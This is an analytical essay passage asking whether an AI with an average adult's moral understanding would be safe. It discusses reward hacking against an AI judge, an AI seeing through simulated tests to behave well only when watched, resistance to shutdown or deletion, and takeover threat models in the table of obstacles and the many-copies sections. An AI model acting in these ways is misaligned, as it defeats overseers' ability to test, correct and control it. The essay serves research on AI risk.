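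Yudkowsky answered Barnett similarly, comparing an AI's understanding of human values to the ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. A builder would need smooth bearings, but making them smoother would not solve the main problem. Another critic in the same discussion noted that a very short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. The program would then have access to an ordinary adult's moral understanding, but nobody would think this had made it good.

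The telephone comparison is a little unfair to language models. A stranger on the phone knows almost nothing about the decision and can't follow the caller's reasoning, whereas a language model uses the same network to judge an action and to choose one. This makes it easier for the model's moral understanding to influence its actions, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Psychopaths are the usual human example of the gap between knowing what is wrong and caring about it. Many of them can say which acts are wrong about as well as anyone else, and they may be good at predicting what will upset people, but they feel little guilt or concern. Optimists can fairly point out that psychopaths are a small minority. Most people are somewhat reluctant to do what they know is cruel. If Byrnes is right about inborn drives, though, that reluctance comes from human biology, and we can't assume that an AI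 would have it.

Training could produce an AI that knows what is right but doesn't care about it. Suppose a developer uses a judge like GPT-4 to grade an agent's work, as in Barnett's strategy. The agent could learn to bring about good outcomes, or it could learn to bring about whatever gets high marks. As long as the judge marks accurately, agents with either goal behave identically, so training favours neither. But if they come across a piece of text that fools the judge into giving full marks to something harmful, the agent that wants good outcomes ignores it and the one that wants high marks uses it, although both could explain why using it is wrong.

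Greater understanding doesn't remove the ambiguity about which goal training will instil. An AI that understands the world well has a clear idea of honesty, which makes honesty easier to instil through training. But it has an equally clear idea of pleasing the grader or making money, and training could instil those goals more easily too.

Soares imagines developers training an AI on a huge record of John von Neumann's thoughts until it can think just as he did. The AI might then use his style of thinking to notice that it is not von Neumann, or even human, and to ask whether it really wants to help the people who built it. Von Neumann might well have asked the same in its position. Soares argues that habits of thought learned from people can lead a mind with other motives to quite different conclusions.

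Barnett's defenders can fairly reply that nobody has produced evidence that GPT-4 only predicts human values and does not hold them. When GPT-4 predicts a helpful answer, it also gives one, and nobody has found a place inside a language model where predictions are separate from desires. Byrnes, though a pessimist, offers a reason why the two are hard to separate. He thinks brains have separate machinery for what they expect and what they desire, whereas a language model has no obvious difference between expecting the next word to be "apple" and wanting it to be.

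But the same ignorance prevents the optimist from saying that the model does care. We can make some progress by studying conduct instead. The driver who dented a parked car showed weak moral motivation by driving away. Researchers can look for the same pattern in an AI by asking it whether an act is wrong and then giving it a reason to do that act. Measured this way, caring comes in degrees. A language model may already care about its users in the sense that it usually acts for their good. People let each other down in unfamiliar situations, under pressure, and when they have conflicting aims, and it is uncertain whether the model would still act for its users' good under those conditions.

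### What holds people back

If moral motivation were the main thing that keeps adults from doing harm, an AI that cared about right and wrong roughly as much as an average adult does would be just as safe. The list of obstacles to world domination in Altair's 2022 essay, *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, helps test this. Altair assumed an AI with no human values, so the first row of the table adapts his answer to an AI that might have them. The other rows follow his judgements.

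| Why people don't take over the world | Does it hold back a human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| They want others to have a say, or prefer a quiet life | Only if the AI has such values and acts on them |
| Great ambition is exhausting | Probably not, unless designers build in something similar |
| Failure could cost them their freedom, their lives or their families | Partly, since an AI may decide that an attempt would probably fail and that ordinary work achieves more |
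| They lack the skill or the resources | Quite possibly, depending on what the AI has access to |
| They are easy to kill | Yes at first, but much less once the AI can copy itself |
| They can't inspect, back up or redesign their own minds | Less than it holds back people, though redesigning itself would take an AI engineer's skill |
| Rivals seize most opportunities | Yes, if there are other AIs of similar ability |
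| People of similar strength do better by leaving one another alone | Doubtful, because an AI that proposed a truce would reveal that it had thought of attacking |

Only the first of the eight reasons concerns morality, and even that one includes people who would rather be left in peace. The fact that almost nobody tries to take over the world is therefore poor evidence about the strength of people's moral motivation, because someone who lacks the talent, money, energy and nerve to become a dictator will not become one whatever he thinks of dictatorship. Several of the other seven reasons are also weaker for an AI.

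The remaining obstacles are considerable. One reader of Altair's essay imagined that a would-be conqueror faces a thousand small obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping him. His chance of getting past all of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The reader thought that if somebody built a thousand ambitious human-level AIs, one of them might succeed, but on these numbers the chance that any would is only about 4%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the obstacles as independent, although in practice a skill that overcomes one would help with many others.

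People also need one another. A dictator depends on soldiers who will fire when ordered and officials who will turn up for work, and any of them may refuse, steal from him or join his enemies. The same reader suggested that a ruler with loyal AIs wouldn't have this problem, because robot soldiers don't rebel and robot managers don't leave for better pay. An AI that could fill these posts with copies of itself might not need human followers. For some time, however, it would need people to keep it running. Altair points out that a human-level AI that killed everyone would not last long unless it first worked out how to keep the electricity on and replace broken hard drives.

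### The ring of Gyges

The suspicion that people behave well mainly because they have to is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. In it, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges, about a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. He gets himself sent to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

Glaucon then asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says most people believe both men would act the same way. On this view, the just man would take what he liked from the market and kill whom he pleased, because people are just only when they are too weak to get away with injustice. Glaucon doesn't hold this view and wants to hear Socrates refute it. Socrates spends much of the book trying, and answers roughly that injustice is a disorder of the soul, so a just person would have no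 use for what the ring offers.

The ring gives Glaucon's just man the opportunity to do wrong without being caught, but it doesn't change his understanding of right and wrong. If Glaucon's cynics are right that he would take that opportunity, an AI that was morally identical to an average person would be as dangerous as an average person with the ring.

The hikers on the cliff path suggest that the cynics go too far. For a few seconds, each hiker could kill another without being caught, much as the shepherd could with his ring, yet they leave one another alone. But a hiker gains nothing by killing a stranger, whereas the shepherd gained a kingdom. Everyday life offers many chances to do serious harm without being caught but few chances to profit enormously from it, so it is a better test of whether people are cruel than of whether they could resist an enormous gain. Experiments on honesty,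 obedience and power come somewhat closer to testing the second.

Developers can watch an AI more closely than anyone could watch the shepherd, which should make it safer. They can record everything a copy reads and writes, whereas a person has private moments. Pope and Belrose add that developers can put an AI in a simulated situation, see what it does, erase its memory and try again with some detail changed. This lets them test repeatedly whether it would abuse a power like the shepherd's. Soares doubts that this would tell them much about a clever AI, which would have many ways to distinguish a simulation from the real world. Such an AI might behave well because it knew the situation was simulated. His doubt is stronger for an AI much cleverer than its testers, but an AI only as clever as a person might also see through a careless test.

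People who think that laws and institutions do more than virtue to keep the peace can accept most of Glaucon's story and still be hopeful. Humans have never had identical values, but they get along because they trade, make contracts and can take one another to court. An AI could be part of the same arrangements, which would give it selfish as well as moral reasons to behave. But courts and contracts restrain people because no single person is strong enough to ignore them, and an AI with a million fast copies might be strong enough.

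### Good neighbours with great power

Even someone who would never misuse the ring for selfish reasons could do a great deal of harm with it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian. The utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, the ecologist wants wild nature to flourish for its own sake, and the Christian wants people to live as God intends. In today's world the three might agree about most policies, such as keeping rivers clean and preventing cruelty to children. But if one of them could remake the world at will, the others might regard the result as a catastrophe.

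Some simple algebra shows how two people who barely disagree could come to differ so much. Ann and Ben each have to divide a continent between wilderness and towns. Ann gives wilderness a weight of 0.51 and towns 0.49, and Ben does the reverse. Let x be the share of the continent that becomes wilderness. If each extra acre of something is as valuable as the last, Ann wants to maximise

0.51x + 0.49(1 − x)

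This increases with x all the way to 1, so she turns the whole continent into wilderness, and Ben covers it with towns. But suppose that each extra acre matters less the more of it there is already, so that Ann instead maximises

0.51 log(x) + 0.49 log(1 − x)

Her best choice is now x = 0.51, and Ben's is 0.49. They would hardly notice if someone swapped their maps.

Small differences in values therefore become disastrous only when the values take a certain form. Most people seem to want a bit of many things, which is more like the second formula. There are exceptions, such as people who think one consideration outweighs everything else. Nobody knows how ordinary values would develop in someone with the power to satisfy them completely.

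Ordinary morality also includes some protection against zealots. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that our values include tolerance, pluralism and helping people whose values differ from our own. An AI with a typical adult's moral understanding would know that it shouldn't force its ideals on everyone, even if it were sure they were right. Grace and Young mention two further replies: human values might prove fairly similar after enough reflection, and the worry applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

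The reply that any ordinary mind would become dangerous with enough power works better against general alarm about AI than it does here, where the comparison is with an average person, who has very little power. If that reply is right, an AI with an ordinary mind is more dangerous than its human equal as soon as it has more power, even if nothing is wrong with its values.

The way people treat animals is a discouraging precedent. Most adults think cruelty to animals is wrong and would stop a stranger from kicking a dog, yet most also buy meat from farms whose methods they would rather not see. They don't hate chickens, but chicken is cheap and the birds are too weak to make anyone take their interests seriously. An AI that had learned ordinary human morality, including this part of it, could neglect people in the same way while feeling mild goodwill toward them.

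On the other hand, even the most powerful human rulers had to worry about plots, invasions and painful deaths, and they committed many of their crimes to protect themselves. An agent with nothing to fear could be generous without risk, so a mild preference for other people's happiness might be enough to make it treat them well. We can't check this against history, because no ruler has ever been completely secure.

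*Safe AI and moral AI* identifies a simpler way for a moral AI to do harm, which is that its morality might be wrong. Developers could make an AI follow a widely accepted moral theory that is false. An ordinary adult in many past societies would have thought slavery acceptable. An AI with that adult's moral understanding and motivation would have met the standard of its time, and enough copies of it could have enforced slavery very effectively.

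### Motives that need not be human

An AI may not need human-like values to be safe, even if having them wouldn't guarantee safety. Carlsmith argues this in a later series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that today's methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that will be fatal to humanity once the AIs are powerful. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, agrees that the drives may well be strange but thinks this matters less than the book claims.

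He uses "human-like" in an unusual sense, for any motive built from human concepts, whether or not any human has it. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, and meant by "paperclip" exactly what we mean, would have a human-like motive. A human-like AI in this sense could clearly be deadly.

Carlsmith also thinks that the standard argument about fragile values proves more than its supporters usually say. They argue that if a powerful agent has values even slightly different from ours and pursues them as hard as it can, the resulting world will be almost worthless to us. But any two people have slightly different values, and one person's values change between twenty and sixty. If the argument is sound, we should worry about giving that kind of power to each other, or even to our future selves. He acknowledges the reply that AIs differ from people far more than people differ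 from one another.

Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one whose plans for the universe we would trust. According to the classic argument, even an AI that wanted exactly the future we want would take over the world, because it could bring about that future more reliably than we could. Whether an AI takes a rogue option depends on how content it is with the alternatives, how much it dislikes the means required, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power. A strong enough aversion to the means could keep it safe even if some of its other desires were strange.

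The refusal has to be about the AI's own present actions. Carlsmith's example is a person who will not lie. She won't tell one lie today even if it would save her from telling five next week or reduce the total amount of lying in the world. An AI that refused to resist shutdown in the same way would let people switch it off even if it expected its replacement to be less obedient.

He thinks motives of this kind can survive small errors. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that recommends the same behaviour throughout training. They would disagree about some bizarre cases, but so would two honest people, and we wouldn't conclude that either person was a liar. Software that recognises pictures of cats makes mistakes no human would make, because it doesn't process images as we do, but it is still reliable enough to use. He thinks refusing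 rogue options is more like recognising a cat than designing the most cat-like thing possible, where any small error in the concept would be magnified.

Ordinary working life offers some support for this. A bank needs its cashier not to steal, but it doesn't need to know her moral theory or her hopes for the distant future. Her reasons for not stealing can even be ones that her manager would find baffling. The bank also counts the till every evening, and Carlsmith likewise wants developers to limit the rogue options that an AI has.

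He sees two main ways the refusals could fail. First, an AI that badly wants some result may find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover. For example, an AI that won't lie may mislead people with true statements. Second, the scruples may have the wrong strength. If they are too weak, the AI will set them aside when it has enough to gain, as the shepherd did. If they are absolute, the AI may become so afraid of breaking a rule by accident that it is useless, so he would give the scruples great but limited weight.

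These problems would arise even for an AI that understood honesty exactly as people do. Strange motives make them harder, because people can't easily predict how such motives will apply to a new case. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people. He is much more hopeful about AIs of roughly intermediate ability than about superintelligent ones, and he wants these earlier, more manageable AIs to help find an alternative before anyone has to rely on such motives to restrain a smarter one.

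## What changes when one character is copied many times

Suppose engineers make a brain emulation, a software copy, of a nurse who has been kind and honest all her life. Because it is a copy, the emulation understands morality as well as she does and cares about it as much. Any extra danger must therefore come from its speed, the number of copies or its circumstances.

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, calls emulations a relatively known quantity compared with other AIs because they have human values. Developers could also choose whose values to copy. Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* suggests someone who has long training in moral philosophy and AI safety and is comfortable existing as many copies. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) says every copy would begin with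 the motives and loyalties of the saved original. Before anyone ran the emulation fast, testers could put copies through staged situations at ordinary speed and watch the software directly.

They might still choose badly. The nurse's good record comes from a life with ordinary opportunities, and nobody has seen how she behaves with a million loyal assistants. Turchin lists ways an emulated person could go wrong, including abuse of power, mental illness and the effects of having no body or friends. He replies that bad behaviour is not the human default and that testing could catch much of it. But an emulation's life would be very strange. If the nurse ran at 100 times human speed, she would wait an hour and forty minutes for a friend outside to take one minute to answer a question.

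Even if the nurse's character stays the same, much of the danger also depends on the world the emulation enters. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but destabilising if computing time is easy to steal.

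### Drift and selection

An emulation running 100 times faster than a person would live through a century in one calendar year. Salamon points out that a developer four years ahead of its rivals could run emulations a thousand times faster than people, giving them four thousand years to work on safety. But those emulations would then have four thousand more years of experience than the person had in the original tests, and nobody knows what that would do to anyone's values.

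Shulman proposes letting each copy work for a short time, then deleting it and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. This would stop the drift, but the economist Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that it could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a gentler possibility than deletion, preserving a mind and asking it later what it thinks of new choices.

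An ordinary decent person might also refuse to let anyone delete her every evening. Shulman thinks some people would agree to it, much as some soldiers are willing to die for their country. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But a developer who needs such volunteers is not emulating an average person.

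Selection could change the population even if each copy drifts only slightly. Shulman describes owners who train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Suppose one copy in a million has become a little more ruthless and gets more work done, so its line of descendants doubles every week relative to the others. After twenty weeks, that line has grown about a millionfold relative to the rest and makes up about half the population. This can happen without anyone wanting ruthless workers. Shulman fears that competition could push owners to accept alterations that raise output but risk insanity or changed values.

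### A million people and a million copies

Now suppose the copies never drift, and that 1% of people (an invented figure) have a dangerous character, meaning they would do serious harm if given the chance. We can then compare a million randomly chosen people with a million copies of one randomly chosen person.

| | A million different people | A million copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who are dangerous | 10,000 | 10,000 |
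| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| Chance that none is dangerous | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that all are dangerous | practically zero | 1% |
| Others who could restrain them | about 990,000 | none, if the character is dangerous |

If each of a million people independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the number of dangerous people has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, and will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500. A million copies of one AI share the same character, so either all of them are dangerous or none are.

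The two populations would be equally dangerous on average if each dangerous agent did a fixed amount of harm, but harm doesn't usually add up that way. Ten thousand dangerous people live among witnesses, police officers and colleagues who won't go along with them, and societies have coped with such minorities for thousands of years. A million dangerous copies would have no decent majority around them, and if they took over, we might have no chance to learn from the mistake.

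We can represent this crudely by letting total harm grow with the square of the number of dangerous agents, because they can help one another. The people then do 10,000², or 100 million, units of harm. The copies have a 1% chance of doing a trillion units, which averages 10 billion. On that assumption, the copies do a hundred times as much harm on average, although the average number of dangerous agents is the same.

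Some harms reverse the comparison. If a single person could release a plague that killed everybody, a million different people would be a disaster, because some of them would certainly be dangerous. With a million copies of one character, there would be a 99% chance that none of them would do it. Uniformity is therefore safer when a harm needs only one willing participant, but more dangerous when it needs many, as taking over a country always has.

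Shulman describes how one saved state, copied billions of times, could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all shared an ideology. These institutions could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. He also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population. That loss would be a catastrophe to people who care about their own survival, but a group of copies devoted to a common cause could treat it as an ordinary round of deletion and replacement.

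Hanson doubts that shared values would help so much. He argues that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that successful organisms and organisations achieve much less loyalty at large scales than at small ones. Coordination also depends on what the shared values are. A million copies of a selfish thief would rob one another, and each would have reason to report the others to the police. The 1% case is frightening only if the copied character is both dangerous and willing to make sacrifices for the group.

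Real people are also less independent than the calculation assumes. They share newspapers, religions and governments, and whole societies have accepted slavery or gone to war together. The true spread for a million people is therefore much wider than 100, though a million people are still unlikely to be as alike as a million copies.

### Failing together

Correlated failure happens when many copies fail in the same way because they share one cause. It can happen even if the copies don't have a bad character, since the cause could be as innocent as a blind spot.

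Suppose a bank has three people check every large payment, and each misses one fraud in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fraud about once in a million frauds. Three copies of one AI with the same blind spot could all miss the same one in a hundred, which is no better than a single checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software, where a model that overlooks a kind of security flaw when it writes a program is likely to overlook it again when it checks the program. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a consensus among agents built on one model looks like reliability, so the copies' agreement can mislead people.

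Correlated mistakes also take away the protection of being able to try elsewhere. Someone whom one employer unfairly turns down can apply to another. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that if all the employers use the same model, they may all reject her for the same mistaken reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern on a larger scale, since a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it.

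Buying models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, especially if they were large or came from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that among AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

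It is harder to establish how much of this agreement is excessive, since students who have never met also get the same hard questions wrong. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the estimated excess can virtually disappear, depending on which models and questions an analyst includes and what the analyst assumes independent models would do. This objection applies to comparisons between different models, so it gives little comfort about copies of one model, which share all their weights.

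### Examining one character

A large advantage of uniformity is that a developer has only one character to examine. When users complained in 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse, Clinton, who worked at the company, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging file. Whatever testers learn about that file applies to every server, and the developer can correct every copy by replacing the file. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, accepts that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and says people need to be able to find and correct those values before they spread.

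A developer can examine one character before copying it a million times, and the result applies to every copy. Suppose the character has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and the examination passes every safe character and catches 99 out of every 100 dangerous ones. If the character passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the average number of dangerous agents among the million copies falls from 10,000 to about 100. To get the same improvement with a million people, someone would have to examine each of them, while the developer could spend that whole budget on one very thorough examination.

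This seems to me the strongest argument for the copies.

This depends on how good the examination is, though, and nobody knows that for any real test. A dangerous character might realize it is being tested, as Soares warned of simulated tests. Developers also have to be careful with corrections, because a bad one reaches every copy as quickly as a good one.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only rates higher than that. Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit for its probability is about 3/n.

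Over a billion tasks, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion tasks, the testers would need about three billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

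Employers know even less about a new nurse, perhaps only what they learned from an interview and a few references. But she has only one career, and if she makes 20 important decisions a day, 230 days a year for 40 years, the same failure rate would give at most about 55 failures in 184,000 decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the work. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not equivalent to the same number of independent trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning could alter the probability of a harmful answer.

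*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a tester should learn from a clean record. Suppose a model does no harm on any of 520 prompts. That result cuts the odds that the model does harm on 1 prompt in 100, rather than 1 in 200, to about a fourteenth of what they were. It cuts the odds of 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, only to 77% of what they were. Existing tests are therefore quite good evidence about common harms but very poor evidence about rare catastrophes.

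Better tests can help more than longer ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that triggers harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If a model shows no harmful behaviour when tested this way once, the odds that it is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 1-in-1,000 rate. Jones and colleagues get more from each query by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet, and extrapolating from the ten queries with the highest estimates. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method still assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did.

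### Bad characters and occasional errors

The 300,000 possible failures could be isolated mistakes, or they could all come from a shared harmful goal. A copy might misread an unusual instruction and delete the wrong file, but the copies around it would still be working normally and could help repair the damage. If every copy has the same harmful goal, the failures all advance that goal, and no copy has any reason to repair them.

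*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar difference by giving models the same task at least 30 times. It divided their errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that gives a different weight every time has variance. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

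That is mildly reassuring about a million copies, because accidents scattered among them are easier to contain than a common purpose. But the tasks were mostly exam questions, programming problems and questions about what a model would do, so a harmful disposition that appears only when there is something to gain might not have affected the results.

A flaw shared by all the copies could look like occasional error for a long time. Suppose it makes them fail in one particular situation, which comes up in 3 tasks out of 10,000. On a normal day, a million copies with one task each produce about 300 failures, scattered among unrelated users. If some event puts every copy in that situation on the same day, all million fail. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly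 $1 trillion off the stock market. For an AI with a weak conscience, the situation might be a real chance to seize power. Testers would find that hard to stage convincingly, and it could arise for many copies at once.

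## How far intelligence decides who is dangerous

Intelligence only partly determines what a person can do, and it may have little to do with what she wants or what her situation lets her do. Many introductions to AI risk nonetheless encourage readers to think that intelligence is what makes an agent dangerous. They argue that humans rule the other animals because humans are cleverer, so something cleverer still would rule humans. On that view, one copy of a human-level AI would be about as dangerous as one person, because it is about as intelligent.

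### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom stated it in 2012, using "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

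The thesis that intelligence doesn't determine goals is easy to accept at human level, since two equally clever sisters can become a nurse and a loan shark. It is more controversial for machines much cleverer than people, because a very intelligent mind might notice that making paperclips forever is pointless. The philosopher Leonard Dung answers two arguments of this kind in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

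One view is that moral reasoning and general intelligence develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that an AI's sensitivity to moral considerations might be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its thinking, and his evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Müller and Cannon add that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive, but argues that it could do so without caring about the conclusions. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to look for a better goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

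People do change their final goals, though, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He first suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a principle. His better suggestion is that an AI's goals may come from a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning.

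In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to score highly. Dung points out that developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by skilfully moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of real-world tasks. If they couldn't, broad competence would rule out at least some goals.

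The second argument comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a clever enough mind can discover them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. A superintelligence would then discover what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first assumption, and 41% the third. Dung replies that the third assumption concerns which judgements count as sincere. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who hold this view would say that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

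In any case, Häggström's argument does not apply to a human-level AI, because an AI with an ordinary adult's moral understanding is unlikely to discover moral truths that everyone else has missed.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it how often a clever machine will have bad goals. Someone could accept it completely and still expect nearly all AIs to be harmless.

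### No wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are both reassured by the idea that intelligence is separate from goals. Pinker thinks people associate intelligence with ambition because natural selection, which is a competition, gave us both. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another. On this view, a machine would want to dominate people only if somebody gave it that desire.

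The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals give an agent the same reasons to acquire money, protect itself and stay switched on. A machine that wanted only to prove theorems could prove more with more computers and none if somebody switched it off, so it might try to take control even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that many real machines would behave like this. She points out that the reply works best for an agent that takes every opportunity to advance its goal and cares about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not spend the time raising money for better chess lessons. Grace also imagines an AI that acts like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would study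 the competition and make strategic plans, but it would never consider tampering with the customers' brains, because nobody designed it for that kind of behaviour.

Most human employees are like this. Whether AIs will be depends partly on what customers pay for. Grace notes that a system that pursues a goal by itself saves its owner from having to plan, but that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who would do anything for the company.

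A more hopeful idea is that intelligence improves people's morals. In a summary of his paper for the site New Work in Philosophy, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of these thinkers were Jewish or lived in countries that Germany attacked, so they had other reasons to oppose it. And when Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, gave the Nazi defendants an IQ test, nearly all of them scored above average, including Hermann Göring, who scored 138.

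### Crime and leadership

Göring was unusual. Among ordinary people, those with lower intelligence test scores are more likely to commit violent crimes. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared the army test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with the men's convictions for violent crime up to 2009. The army had tested nearly all Swedish men at about 18 and scored them on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

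They looked most closely at pairs of brothers. Among full brothers, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average and men with at least one scored 3.9, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. Among half-brothers, the gap was just under 0.6. The paper's conclusion puts the gap at more than one standard deviation, which its figures don't support. Men convicted of robbery or homicide scored 3.6 on average.

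A boy's home might affect both his test score and his behaviour, but adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town made almost no difference to the link between them. Social class may be a weaker cause of crime than people assume. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* reports that the first meta-analysis of class and crime, which pooled 35 studies in 1978, found an average effect of only −0.09, where zero would mean no link. But when Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the link between intelligence and violence fell by almost half. Errors in the test would account for some of that fall, and the brothers' shared upbringing probably accounts for much of the rest.

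A rough calculation from their results gives these chances of ever having a violent conviction:

| | One standard deviation below average | Average score | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the link among all the men | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Using the link between full brothers | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues suspect that less intelligent ones are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. That can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also find the link between lower intelligence and offending when they ask people what they have done. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review that found the link in both official records and self-reports, and puts the typical IQ gap at half a standard deviation.

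Large-scale harm usually requires power over other people, and intelligence gives people only a modest advantage in getting it. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples, found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. If both traits follow a bell curve, the cleverer of two randomly chosen people would be the stronger leader 57 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The correlation was higher when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of a written test, so some leaders may seem cleverer partly because they are leaders.

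Grace gives similar examples. An American with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, which is an advantage but doesn't bring control over the world. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little influence.

We can't infer from this what a clever agent with bad intentions could do. The Swedish figures are averages for men at each level of intelligence, and clever men tend to have better jobs and more to lose. They may also be less impulsive, which Frisell and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for the whole link. An AI could score well on tests without having a career or self-control. Measuring what intelligence adds to danger would require comparing people who were equally willing to do harm but differed in intelligence.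 The closest we have is a handful of clinical studies of psychopaths, some of which suggest that the cleverer ones are more violent.

Counting offenders also leaves out how much harm each one does. Suppose clever people are half as likely as others to commit crimes, but a clever criminal does ten times as much damage. Clever people would then do five times as much damage per person, although conviction rates would make them look safer. The financier Bernard Madoff's fraud cost investors billions of dollars, but he would not have appeared in a register of violent crime.

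### Conquistadors and a doomsday cult

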